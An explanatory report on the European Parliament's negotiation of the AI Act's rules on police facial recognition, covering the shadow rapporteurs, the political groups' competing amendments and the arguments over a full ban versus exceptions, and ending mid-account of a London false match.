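# Shadow rapporteurs and political group positions on the AI Act in the European Parliament

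## Who the negotiators were and what they had to settle

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law on the sale and use of AI systems in the EU's 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The law regulates AI systems according to their level of risk. It bans a short list of practices, sets conditions for "high-risk" systems, such as many of those that police forces and employers use, and places few or no requirements on most other software. According to *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, EU lawmakers signed the law in June 2024 and it entered into force that August.

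Fourteen members negotiated the Parliament's text of the AI Act, two from each of its seven political groups, which are alliances of national parties. Two of the fourteen led the work, and the other twelve were called "shadow rapporteurs". The sharpest dispute in the Parliament was over the ban on police use of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily traits with a database.

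### How a bill passes through the Parliament

The Commission writes the bill. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on the same text. They have up to three readings to do so, but in the 2019–2024 term they settled every such bill at first reading or early in the second, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. So the Parliament's initial position, and the people who negotiate it with the Council, matter a lot.

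Each bill goes first to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur. The political groups' lead members on the committee share out the bills among the groups, and the group that gets a bill picks the rapporteur from its own members. The rapporteur drafts the committee's report, which is in effect a long list of changes to the Commission's text, and speaks for the Parliament on the bill until the legislative process ends.

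Every other group may name a shadow rapporteur. Under Rule 215 of the Parliament's rules of procedure, as in force in May 2023 (European Parliament, 2023), a shadow follows the report and looks for compromises in the committee on the group's behalf. In practice, members mostly volunteer for the role because the subject interests them, and group leaders seldom assign it. Shadows may therefore care more about a bill, or hold stronger views on it, than their group colleagues. They also cannot guarantee those colleagues' votes. Members vote individually and in person, so a deal that a shadow has struck can fail in the plenary vote.

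Members of the committee then table amendments. On the AI Act, the numbering ran past 3,000. Because nobody can vote sensibly on that many, the rapporteur and the shadows meet, usually for months, to write compromise amendments, each of which replaces several competing ones. The committee votes on the compromises first, and if one passes, the amendments that conflict with it fall. Members cannot ask for separate votes on parts of a compromise.

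The text goes from the committee to the plenary, the full Parliament. The President normally puts the committee's amendments to a single collective vote, but a political group or a twentieth of the members can demand a separate vote on one part of the text. They can also demand a roll-call vote, which records how each member voted. When competing amendments target the same passage, Parliament usually votes first on the one that departs furthest from the original text. Adoption requires only a simple majority of votes cast, and abstentions do not count.

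The next stage is the trilogues, which are closed negotiations among Parliament, Council and Commission. The rapporteur leads the Parliament's team, the committee chair presides, and the shadows of all groups that wish to take part may attend. On the AI Act, these meetings began in June 2023 and were still going on that October, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Any agreement returns to the committee and then to the plenary, usually for one vote on the whole text. A member who dislikes a single article can then do little except vote against the entire law. The plenary vote before the trilogues was therefore the real opportunity to change the article on biometric identification.

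### Why two committees shared the bill

For most of 2021, one committee seemed likely to handle the Act. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), an earlier edition of the same briefing, listed the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) as the provisional lead and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei as the only rapporteur. It did not list the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE).

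IMCO had an obvious claim to the bill because its remit includes technical standards for goods, the digital single market and the economic interests of consumers. The Commission had built the AI Act much like a product-safety law, with conformity checks and the CE mark that appears on toys and lifts. But the bill also regulated police, and the Commission based it on two articles of the EU treaties: Article 114, which concerns the single market, and Article 16, which concerns personal data. According to the Commission's reasons, reprinted in the committees' joint report (European Parliament, 2023), Article 16 supported only the restrictions on live biometric identification by police in public places. Those restrictions, which later caused the quarrel, took the bill furthest outside IMCO's remit and into that of LIBE, which deals with fundamental rights, data protection and police cooperation.

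The Conference of Presidents, made up of the Parliament's President and the group leaders, decides who should handle a bill when committees disagree. Under Rule 58 it can order a joint committee procedure if the matter is of major importance and falls inseparably within the remit of several committees. A committee has four weeks to refer such a question, and the Conference has six weeks to decide it. The Conference ordered a joint procedure for the AI Act, but slowly. The Parliament had announced the bill in June 2021 and did not announce the joint procedure until 16 December. Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, chosen by LIBE, had become co-rapporteurs on 1 December.

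The two committees held their first joint meeting on the bill on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) gives that date as the start of parliamentary work. By April the co-rapporteurs had finished the single draft report that Rule 58 requires, and Parliament published it under both their names (European Parliament, 2022). One of the report's early amendments widened the role of Article 16, so that data protection would support the whole regulation and not just its provisions on police cameras.

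The joint procedure also meant that about a hundred members of the two committees voted together on the whole text. An IMCO member who was an expert in toy safety therefore had the same say over police surveillance as a LIBE member who had spent years on data protection.

Other committees also wanted a role in the bill, and Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) counted seven that had one. Among them was the Legal Affairs committee, which won exclusive competence over a few matters, such as transparency requirements and human supervision of AI systems. Its rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, was also a shadow rapporteur in the main negotiations.

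### The fourteen negotiators

The Parliament had 705 seats at the time. The numbers in the table are rounded because groups gained and lost a few members from month to month. The remaining seats belonged to members without a group, who had no shadow rapporteur.

| Group | Place on the spectrum | Seats, mid-2023 | IMCO | LIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right: Christian democrats and moderate conservatives | about 175 | Deirdre Clune (Ireland) | Axel Voss (Germany) |
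| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Centre-left | about 145 | Brando Benifei (Italy), rapporteur | Petar Vitanov (Bulgaria) |
| Renew Europe | Liberal centre | about 100 | Svenja Hahn (Germany) | Dragoş Tudorache (Romania), rapporteur |
| Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA) | Green left, with regionalist parties | about 70 | Kim van Sparrentak (Netherlands) | Sergey Lagodinsky (Germany) |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National-conservative right | about 65 | Kosma Złotowski (Poland) | Rob Rooken (Netherlands) |
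| Identity and Democracy (ID) | Far right | about 60 | Jean-Lin Lacapelle (France), probably | Jaak Madison (Estonia), probably |
| The Left | Radical left | just under 40 | Kateřina Konečná (Czechia) | Cornelia Ernst (Germany) |

The Socialists and Renew each had one shadow, while every other group had two. A group does not need a shadow in a committee where one of its own members is the rapporteur. The Socialists therefore needed one only in LIBE, because Benifei was rapporteur in IMCO, and Renew needed one only in IMCO, because Tudorache was rapporteur in LIBE.

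The shadow rapporteurs' names are certain, but their committees are slightly less so. Madiega's 2024 briefing lists the twelve shadows by group without assigning them to committees. The 2021 edition, written when only IMCO was involved, names five of them, from Clune to Konečná. All five were still on the list in 2024, so IMCO's original team seems to have stayed in place throughout. The others were therefore probably LIBE's shadows, which fits what is known of them. Lagodinsky sat on the Civil Liberties committee, according to *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a profile from the German Greens' foundation, Heinrich Böll Stiftung. Voss was also a member. Of the bills and reports in *18 Shadow reports of Petar Vitanov*, a list on Parltrack, an independent site that republishes parliamentary records, eleven belonged to LIBE alone. The ID pair is harder to assign, because the group had no IMCO shadow in the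 2021 list and either member could have filled either place.

The Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left together had roughly 355 seats, a bare majority if all their members attended and voted the same way, which never happens. The EPP, ECR and ID had about 300. Renew's hundred members could therefore decide any vote that split Parliament between left and right, but the group included both civil libertarians and members of governing parties responsible for police forces. Police use of facial recognition did not split Parliament neatly between left and right, as Rooken's amendments alone would show.

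Parliament kept some of these arrangements when the Commission proposed changes to the Act in 2025. The same two committees handled the bill jointly, and their report, which the European Parliament published, again has a rapporteur from each. Voss was back as a LIBE shadow, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

### The Commission's text on police cameras

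Article 5(1)(d) of the 2021 proposal, together with the paragraphs that governed its use, divided the negotiators. Parltrack's *Activities of Rob Rooken related to 2021/0106(COD)* sets out the Commission's wording alongside the changes Rooken sought. The article banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except where "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes.

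Police could search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. They could act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. They could also detect, locate, identify or prosecute a person who had committed a serious crime or was suspected of one. A crime counted as serious if it appeared in the EU's law on the European arrest warrant and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The arrest-warrant list has 32 categories, which include fraud and product counterfeiting as well as murder and terrorism. This was easily the widest of the three exceptions, because most police forces deal with fraud suspects at large more often than with missing children or imminent attacks.

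For all three, police needed authorisation before each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. The judge or authority had to find, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use was necessary and proportionate. Police also had to weigh the harm that might occur without the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone it would scan, and keep to limits on time, place and persons.

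In "a duly justified situation of urgency", police could also start using the system without authorisation and request it during or after the use. The Commission's text set no deadline for that request and no rule for what should happen to the results if the authority refused it.

The exceptions would have applied only in member states that passed a national law to allow them, and each state could choose which purposes and which offences to include. Police in the other states would have been completely banned from using live identification in public. Both sides in the Parliament nevertheless tended to argue as though the exceptions would be in force everywhere.

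The ban was also narrow in that it covered only the use of the systems, and only by law enforcement. Companies could still sell them. Madiega's 2021 briefing lists border control, marketplaces, public transport and schools as settings where facial recognition could remain lawful if the system passed a conformity assessment before it entered the market.

The most important limit in the negotiations was the phrase "real-time". The Commission used it for systems that capture, compare and identify without significant delay, and included short delays so that police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. It classed all other remote biometric identification as "post".

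In real-time identification, software compares passengers' faces with a police watch list as they walk past a camera in a railway station, so an officer can stop a person on the platform. If police instead run a recording from the camera through the same software and database a week later to learn who was there, that is post identification. The Commission's proposal banned the live scan unless it fell under one of the three exceptions, but allowed the search of the recording. The system used for that search would count as high-risk, which brought duties such as human oversight and an assessment by an outside body before it went on sale, but Article 5 did not require police to ask a judge before they used it.

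The fourteen negotiators had at least two separate decisions to make: whether to keep any exceptions to the ban on live identification, and whether to extend the ban to recordings. Some groups wanted the exceptions deleted, while others wanted them kept or widened. A member could favor strict rules for live identification and looser ones for recordings.

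## The case for a full ban, and who made it

The co-rapporteurs' draft report of April 2022 left the Commission's article on police cameras unchanged. Two months later, individual members proposed changes, including Benifei and Tudorache, who each signed amendments with his own group. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), dated a few days before the committees voted, lists 99 amendments that would fall if the negotiators' compromise on the subject passed. Ten of them would delete the exception for finding victims and missing children, ten the exception for imminent threats and terrorist attacks, and twelve the exception for suspects of serious crimes.

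Most of the signatures came from the left and the centre. Both negotiators from each of the Socialist, Green and Renew groups signed amendments deleting all three exceptions, as did Cornelia Ernst of The Left. Her fellow shadow rapporteur Kateřina Konečná signed only the deletion of the third exception, though she also signed an opening sentence that allowed no exceptions.

Three members further right also proposed deleting all three exceptions. Two sat in the ECR group: Rob Rooken, its shadow rapporteur, and Jorge Buxadé of Spain's Vox party. The third, Peter Pollák, a Slovak EPP member, co-signed his amendments with four members of Renew.

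Part of this coalition formed before the amendments. In October 2021 Parliament adopted a report on AI in criminal law by rapporteur Petar Vitanov. It called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. Breyer, Vitanov and colleagues (2021) had signed an open letter on that report. The signatories included at least five of the AI Act's fourteen negotiators (Vitanov, Benifei, Ernst, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky) and two Renew members, Claudia Gamon and Karen Melchior.

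### When a deletion is not a ban

Deleting the exceptions produces a full ban only if the prohibition itself remains. Three Swedish EPP members, led by Jörgen Warborn, proposed deleting the whole point, including the prohibition, which would have left police freer than under the Commission's text.

Buxadé's deletions are easy to misread for a different reason: he replaced the Commission's three exceptions with two of his own. His opening words, in Parltrack's *17 Amendments of Jorge BUXADÉ VILLALBA related to 2021/0106(COD)*, stop police from using or installing the systems in public places, "except in relation to border control" and in the fight against terrorism. Police could no longer have used the systems to look for a fraud suspect or a missing child. But the Commission had allowed their use against a terrorist attack, and "the fight against terrorism" is much broader. It could cover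 a standing watch list at every large railway station.

Buxadé kept the requirement of authorisation by a judge or independent authority and extended it to recordings. He also added a rule missing from the Commission's text, that police could not use the results of a search if its justification failed the tests of necessity and proportionality. He wanted tighter rules in several respects but did not support a full ban.

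### How far each text went

| Members and amendment | Recordings as well as live use? | Sale as well as use? | Who would be bound | Exceptions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (1238) | Yes | Yes | Everyone | None |
| Rooken, ECR (1236) | Yes | Yes | Police, perhaps others | None |
| Hahn, Tudorache and others, Renew (1234) | No | No | Police | None |
| Buxadé, ECR (1241) | Yes | No, but installation too | Police | Border control and counter-terrorism |

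The Left's version, in Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, was the broadest. It would have kept remote identification systems off the market if anyone might use them in public places or online. The ban would have applied to a supermarket or a football club as well as the police. As a fallback in case some exceptions survived, the Left tabled two further amendments extending the Commission's authorisation rules to online spaces.

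Renew's main text, reproduced in Parltrack's *Activities of Samira RAFAELA related to 2021/0106(COD)*, prohibited live identification by police without exceptions. Its signatories also deleted the authorisation rules, since there would be no permitted uses left to authorise. In its *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Eurosmart, an industry association that preferred the Commission's approach, interpreted both the main Socialist text and the main Renew text as a complete ban on live identification by police.

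The voting list gives a rough ranking of the rest, because the texts furthest from the Commission's wording normally come first. Distance from that wording is not quite the same as strictness. The Left's two versions follow Warborn's deletion, with a text by Sophie in 't Veld and two other Renew members between them. The Greens come next, followed by Vitanov's group of Socialists, the Dutch national conservative Rooken, co-rapporteur Benifei's group of Socialists, and then Renew's main text.

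According to Parltrack, Rooken proposed other amendments to ban the sale and use of emotion recognition systems, which infer a person's feelings from the face, voice or body. He also wanted to ban biometric categorisation, meaning software that sorts people by sex, ethnic origin or similar traits based on their bodies, and to end police access to private face databases.

Rooken's amendment to ban emotion recognition matches one of Konečná's almost word for word. Konečná and Samira Rafaela of Renew also proposed banning the profiling of people who cross borders, using the same long sentence. Members of three groups were probably working from shared drafts, perhaps supplied by campaigners. That makes Rooken's amendments weaker evidence of a civil-libertarian current in his group, particularly as he signed the main one alone. His fellow ECR shadow rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski, rewrote the first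 exception, kept the second, deleted the third and added a new one.

The groups that supported a ban were not united either. Morten Løkkegaard, Sandro Gozi and Ondřej Kovařík, all of Renew, signed Svenja Hahn's amendment on manipulative AI but not her amendment on police cameras, which concerned the same article. Christel Schaldemose, whose Social Democrats then governed Denmark, signed Benifei's text on manipulation but not the one on biometric identification. A missing signature is not a vote against, but all four are missing on an issue where a governing party has to answer for its police forces.

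Campaigners saw more support for a ban in the amendments. *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (September 2022), from the digital rights network EDRi, counted 24 members "representing 158 MEPs" who demanded a complete ban. Even if the 24 could have delivered all 158 votes, that was less than a quarter of Parliament.

### What The Left and the Greens did not get

Parliament's text of June 2023 went further than the main Renew amendment. According to Pingen (2023), *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, the text banned live remote identification in public places outright. It also banned biometric categorisation by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or religion, and identification from recordings except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's authorisation. It banned emotion recognition in policing, at borders, and in workplaces and schools, while The Left had also asked for a general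 ban.

The largest gap concerned migrants. Konečná and her colleagues wanted to ban remote identification in migration management, border surveillance and humanitarian aid. They also wanted to forbid authorities from using AI to score the risk an individual migrant poses, or to forecast movements of people in order to stop them. Rafaela, a Renew member, also proposed the last two bans. Parliament kept most such systems legal but classified them as high-risk. Amnesty International welcomed the ban on mass surveillance but objected that Parliament had left out refugees and migrants. It also wanted the final law to ban the development and export of such technology.

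The Greens got part of what they wanted on this subject. One of their amendments, listed on Parltrack, proposed a recital (a paragraph of the law's preamble) declaring that states must not use AI to get around the 1951 Refugee Convention or to deny people safe legal routes into the EU. Rafaela proposed nearly the same sentence, and it remains in the preamble of the final law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but a recital does not ban anything by itself.

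The Greens also failed to get a ban on automated behaviour surveillance, which is software that scans camera feeds for conduct its makers class as suspicious, such as loitering or running, and alerts an operator. The software does not need to compare anyone with a database, so a ban on biometric identification does not cover it. The difference may not matter much to someone standing in a square, because the system still singles them out and an officer may still come over.

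### Why they opposed any exception

The argument for a full ban started from the Commission's own reasoning. The Commission had written in its preamble that live identification can affect the private life of much of the population, "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling, and that police have little chance to check or correct a match when they must act at once. Two amendments in Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* kept all of this reasoning and added the conclusion that the law should prohibit the practice. Two more deleted the next paragraph, in which the Commission had drawn the same conclusion but then listed exceptions for worthy purposes, which would not remove any harm that comes from the scanning itself.

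To find one wanted person, facial recognition software must scan every face that passes. When police want to search a house, a judge can ask why they suspect the people who live there, but at a railway station police scan crowds of people, nearly all of whom they have no reason to suspect. A court order can limit the list of wanted persons, the hours and the place, but it cannot limit the scanning to suspects, because the software can only find them by scanning everyone. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) accordingly denied that the technology had anything to do with "targeted searches".

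The same statement cited error rates "of up to 99%". That figure can make sense as the share of alerts that are false, even if the software usually matches faces correctly. If one wanted man walks through a station among 100,000 other people, and the system wrongly matches one face in a thousand, it will raise about 100 false alerts and at most one true one. Officers would then stop about 100 innocent people, and could still miss the man if he had covered his face. According to Agence Europe, Vitanov warned in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023 that "those who want to hide will succeed and innocent people will pay the price".

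People would fear being watched even if the system made no errors, and perfect accuracy would make that fear worse. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (May 2022), from 53 organisations, argued that remote identification "destroys the possibility of anonymity in public" and with it the essence of free expression and assembly. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration cannot check which list the police have loaded that day, so on this view a lawful exception is enough to keep some people at home, even if police never use it there. Tudorache stated the aim in the June debate: "We do not want mass surveillance or facial recognition throughout the EU."

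The last argument is that governments will face pressure to expand the permitted uses. Once a government has installed cameras, software and a database to find missing children, each additional use costs very little and requires only an amendment to the list of permitted purposes. The pressure can also come through private systems. An article on the website of Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, describes door locks with cameras that send their footage to a central data centre. Residents install them for convenience, and the footage could later reach the police. The Left's ban on sales would have guarded against this danger much better than Renew's text, which covered only what the police did.

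### Hungary as a test

Hungary soon offered a test of that prediction. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that break the country's rules against showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Attending such an assembly became a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The legislation also let police identify participants by facial recognition and extended the technology's use to all petty offences.

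Hungary had created its central system for comparing faces under a 2015 law, so the police did not have to build one when, ten years later, a parliamentary majority authorised its use on people at a peaceful march. This is close to what supporters of a ban had predicted, and it affected the freedom they worried about most, freedom of assembly.

But the Hungarian case is better evidence for extending the ban to recordings than for deleting the three exceptions to the ban on live use. Attending a banned march was not among the offences that the Commission's text covered, so live identification of the marchers would have been unlawful with or without the exceptions. The AI Act's prohibitions had applied since February 2025, and the legal dispute was over whether the Hungarian checks, which compare still images with a register, were fast enough to count as live, as civil liberties groups argued.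 If they were not, the ban on live use did not cover them. Parliament's limits on recordings would have, because those limits required a serious crime and a judge's authorisation.

The evidence on deterrence is also mixed. A record crowd of more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and police later announced that they would not penalise the participants. The threat may have drawn some people out in protest. It is not known how many others stayed away, but those with jobs or families at risk had the most reason to.

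### What police could still do

Opponents replied that a full ban would leave police powerless when a killer or kidnapper walked past their cameras. Benifei answered that police could still use recorded footage. Under Parliament's text, they could compare faces in footage from the scene of a serious crime with a database if a judge approved.

This is a good answer for catching suspects. A search of recordings starts from something that has already happened, so a judge can ask which crime, which camera and which hour. Investigators also have time to check a match before an arrest. The answer is weaker for the other two exceptions. Recorded footage may show where an attacker went afterwards, but it will not prevent the attack. Parliament's exception for recordings also covered only the prosecution of serious crimes, so it would not have helped to find a child who had wandered off.

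The Left and Rooken could not have given Benifei's answer, because they wanted to prohibit searches of recordings as well. Amnesty International held that no use of remote identification complies with human rights, which rules out recordings too. This position was more consistent than Benifei's, since software that searches a day of station footage measures every passenger's face, just as the live system does, but Benifei's gave him a reply to the police.

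## The case for police exceptions, and who made it

The members who wanted to keep some live identification had no common text. Their amendments of June 2022 ranged from deleting the ban to allowing fewer uses than the Commission had proposed, and members often signed only with colleagues from their own country.

### Wider exceptions from the EPP's negotiators

Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, the EPP's two shadow rapporteurs, kept the ban and its three exceptions but widened two of them. Their amendments on Parltrack dropped the requirement that a threat be "imminent" and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. They defined critical infrastructure as anything necessary for a service that vital societal functions or economic activities depend on, which includes power stations, hospitals and airports. Police could arguably have asked to scan a terminal because climate activists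 planned to block the runway, even if nobody's life was at risk.

For suspects, they kept the Commission's list of offences and added those for which national law sets a maximum sentence of at least five years. Each country would have chosen its own additions, so the list could have grown without any change to EU law. They also replaced "perpetrator or suspect" with "a natural person" sought for an investigation, a prosecution or the enforcement of a sentence, and that wording could include a witness.

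Their opening sentence also seems to have dropped the words "strictly necessary". This matters less than it sounds, because they did not change the paragraph that allowed judges to approve only necessary and proportionate uses. They were stricter than the Commission about urgent cases. Police who started without authorisation would have had to request it "without undue delay" and stop at once if the judge refused, though the amendment had no rule on matches already made.

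Two amendments to other parts of the bill could have loosened the rules on recordings. Voss and Clune wanted systems on the Commission's high-risk list to count as high-risk only if they would make "a final decision" that puts health, safety or fundamental rights significantly at risk. Software that suggests a match for an officer to confirm arguably makes no final decision. A similar amendment by Kosma Złotowski of the ECR, listed on Parltrack, would have exempted systems that only produce a recommendation for a person to act on. Under either amendment, police searches of recordings might have been exempt from the high-risk duties, which were the main limits the Commission had placed on them.

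Some other EPP members only partly followed the group's negotiators. The European Parliament's voting list shows that Eva Maydell of Bulgaria co-signed their amendment on threats but not the ones on suspects or the opening sentence. Six Polish members, among them Krzysztof Hetman, the former prime minister Jerzy Buzek and the former foreign minister Radosław Sikorski, tabled their own opening sentence but proposed no changes to the three exceptions. Their text comes last among the competing versions in the voting order, so it was probably the closest to the Commission's.

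### The Swedish proposal to drop the ban

Jörgen Warborn, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, all from Sweden's Moderate Party, proposed deleting the prohibition. Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Tomas TOBÉ related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) shows that they also proposed deleting the paragraphs on proportionality, authorisation and national laws, and adding live police identification to the list of high-risk uses. Warborn had proposed the same change in the Transport Committee, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

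Companies would then have had to meet the high-risk requirements before selling such a system to the police. These included managing its risks, testing it, making it keep logs and designing it so that people could oversee it. These duties mostly concern how a company builds the product, and do not restrict whom police may look for or how long they may leave the cameras on.

For that, police would have had to look to national law and the EU's 2016 data protection directive for law enforcement. The directive allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards for the people concerned. But it contains no list of permitted purposes and does not require a judge to approve each use. It governed police facial recognition before the AI Act, so the Swedes were in effect proposing to keep existing law and add product rules.

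The Swedes left a reference to authorisation by a judge or independent authority in the preamble, but changed the Commission's "each use" to "use", and no article would have required authorisation. A government could have concluded that one authorisation was enough for a permanent camera network. They also deleted the Commission's paragraph on the "feeling of constant surveillance", which Dragoş Tudorache had kept as the reason for a full ban.

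The three generally disliked regulation, and wrote in another amendment that Europe needed "a permissive legislative framework". They wanted lower fines and no public database of high-risk systems. It is hard to tell how much of their position on police cameras came from concern about crime and how much from their dislike of regulation.

### Narrower exceptions from the right

The amendments from the two groups to the right of the EPP were, surprisingly, stricter in several ways.

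Złotowski, two other Poles and the Slovak Eugen Jurzyca deleted the exception for crime suspects and added one for missing persons, "especially those who are minors" or who have medical conditions that affect memory, communication or independent decisions. The Commission's first exception left it unclear whether police could have searched for a man with dementia who had walked out of a care home. Złotowski's text would have clearly allowed it. His group also shortened the Commission's first exception, probably to remove missing children, since the new exception covered them.

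Vincenzo Sofo of Italy tabled a second amendment, co-signed by Złotowski, to delete the exception for suspects. Rob Rooken and Jorge Buxadé also proposed deleting it, for their own reasons, so every ECR amendment to that exception would have removed it. The group was divided along national lines over which exceptions should remain. Rooken, who is Dutch, wanted none, Buxadé, who is Spanish, wanted to keep border control and counter-terrorism, and the Polish members wanted to keep threats and missing people.

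In ID, Jean-Lin Lacapelle and other members of France's National Rally, joined by the German Markus Buchheit, kept all three exceptions. But Parltrack's *182 Amendments of Hélène LAPORTE related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022), which includes their joint amendments, shows that they proposed extending the ban beyond the police. Their version would have prevented a supermarket from running a live watch list of shoplifters, which the Commission's ban did not. They exempted systems that check a person's identity at the entrance to a protected place, and the administrative procedures of tax and customs authorities.

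They appear to have raised the threshold for suspects from a maximum sentence of three years to ten, and dropped the arrest-warrant list so that the qualifying offences would depend on each country's criminal law. A judge could have authorised a search only for a limited period and scope, and police would have needed a new request to extend it. In an amendment to the preamble, Laporte described live identification as constant surveillance, not just a feeling of it.

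Alessandra Basso and five colleagues from the League, the Italian party in ID, tabled a separate version of the exception for threats and terrorist attacks. They did not sign Lacapelle's amendments on police cameras.

| Text | Missing people and victims | Threats | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Potential crime victims, including missing children | Imminent threats to life or safety; terrorist attacks | Listed offences with a maximum of three years or more |
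| Voss and Clune, EPP | Unchanged | Need not be imminent; health and critical infrastructure added | Also other national offences with a maximum of five years or more |
| Warborn and others, EPP | No list of purposes | No list of purposes | No list of purposes |
| Złotowski and others, ECR | Any missing person added | Unchanged | Not allowed |
| Lacapelle and others, ID | Unchanged | Unchanged | Probably ten years or more |

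A majority for exceptions would therefore have needed support from MEPs who disagreed about the most important one, the exception for suspects. Złotowski and Voss could both have voted for an exception to find missing children, but Złotowski was closer to the Greens on suspects.

### The argument for a narrow use

The case for exceptions is clearest when a child has been kidnapped. Police get a recent photograph from the parents and ask a judge for permission to search for that one face at the stations and airports of one region for 24 hours. Facial recognition software compares each passenger with the photograph and ignores everyone who does not match. Searching recordings could show that the child boarded a train two hours ago, but a live alert could get an officer to the platform before the train leaves. Officers are already allowed to stand on that platform and compare every face with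 the photograph, and supporters of exceptions see the software as a faster way to do the same job.

Fugitives can pose the same problem. In December 2016 Anis Amri drove a lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin, in an attack that killed 12 people, and then travelled through the Netherlands, Belgium and France to Italy. A camera at Lyon's main station filmed him three days after the attack, when newspapers across Europe had already printed his name and photograph. Italian police shot him near Milan the next morning, after stopping him for a routine identity check. Recordings helped investigators work out his route only after his death. A live system might have caught him in Lyon, if it had recognised him and officers had been close enough.

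Supporters could add that the Commission had already struck a balance by requiring a judge's approval and leaving each country to decide whether to allow exceptions. A full ban would take that decision away from every national parliament, including those whose voters wanted the exceptions.

Jeroen Lenaers of the Netherlands and Geoffroy Didier of France, both EPP members, defended police exceptions in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023. The EPP failed to get them into Parliament's text, Biometric Update reported in *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

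This is a good argument for the Commission's first two exceptions and a weaker one for the third, which also covered fraud and product counterfeiting. It gives little support to the changes Voss and Clune wanted, because an argument that rests on an emergency is an odd reason to delete the word "imminent".

The member states' governments also supported exceptions. The position they adopted in the Council in December 2022 was somewhat wider than the Commission's text. It added critical infrastructure and health, dropped the word "imminent", and allowed searches over other national offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years. Voss and Clune had tabled nearly the same wording six months earlier, probably borrowing from Council drafts that had circulated since late 2021. *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, an article in the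 European criminal law journal eucrim, nevertheless described the Council's position as aligned with the Commission's, and Parliament's as narrower.

### What London's figures show

The case for an exception depends partly on how well live identification works. Some of the best figures come from London, where police use the technology often, although the AI Act does not apply there. The Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces during 203 operations between September 2024 and September 2025. The system raised 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and the operations led to 962 arrests.

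So about 99.5% of the alerts were correct, almost the reverse of the error rates of up to 99% that the Greens had cited. Opponents can no longer argue that the technology mostly picks out the wrong people, even if older systems did.

Ten false alerts in 3.1 million scans is about one in 315,000. At that rate, a station with 500,000 passengers a day would produce about 1.6 false alerts a day, or 580 a year, and ten such stations would produce 5,800. The drawback of permanent scanning is that each false alert could lead officers to stop an innocent person in public and ask for proof of identity.

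The number of false alerts also depends on how many people police are looking for, because every extra face on the watch list is another chance of a wrong match. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London software in 2023. At one setting, it found about one false alert per 6,000 people with a list of 10,000 faces, and one per 60,000 with a list of 1,000. If that pattern holds for shorter lists, a list of one face would give one false alert per 60 million people. The station with 500,000 passengers a day would then have one roughly every four months.

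This strengthens the case for narrow exceptions considerably. A search for one kidnapped child would wrongly flag almost nobody, but a standing watchlist of everyone wanted for an offence on the Commission's list would contain thousands of faces and bring back the false alerts. On accuracy alone, the exceptions for children and specific threats are much easier to defend than the one for suspects. This doesn't answer the objection that people dislike being scanned even when the software is right.

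The arrests are harder to interpret. London's police made roughly one arrest for every 3,300 faces scanned, and more than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. But these figures don't show how many of the 962 people officers would have caught anyway, or what the same officers could have done with their time elsewhere. Some of the offences may fall below the threshold in the Commission's text. Wanted people make up most of London's lists, so the totals are weak evidence about kidnapped children or terrorists on the run, the cases that supporters of exceptions talk about most.

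### Thresholds and human checks

Supporters reply that police can limit false matches. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert only if the score passes a threshold that police can set. London's police use a stricter threshold than the one used for the laboratory figures above, which probably explains much of why their false alerts are so much rarer. An officer then compares the two pictures before approaching anyone, and can clear up most remaining mistakes with a short conversation.

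Judging by the London numbers, this mostly works, but a stricter threshold also makes the system miss more of the people on the list. At the laboratory's setting, it recognised 89% of them as they walked past, in a test where nobody was trying to hide. Police looking for a terrorist may want to lower the threshold, since missing him would be worse than stopping a few strangers. But the laboratory found that at lower thresholds the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others. Even at London's stricter setting, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. That is worrying, although ten cases are too few to prove much and police do not place the cameras evenly across the city.

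The human check can fail too, because an officer who has just received an alert may well trust the software more than the person in front of them. In February 2024 the London system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, who volunteers to keep young people away from knife crime. Officers questioned Thompson for about 20 minutes near London Bridge and asked for fingerprints.

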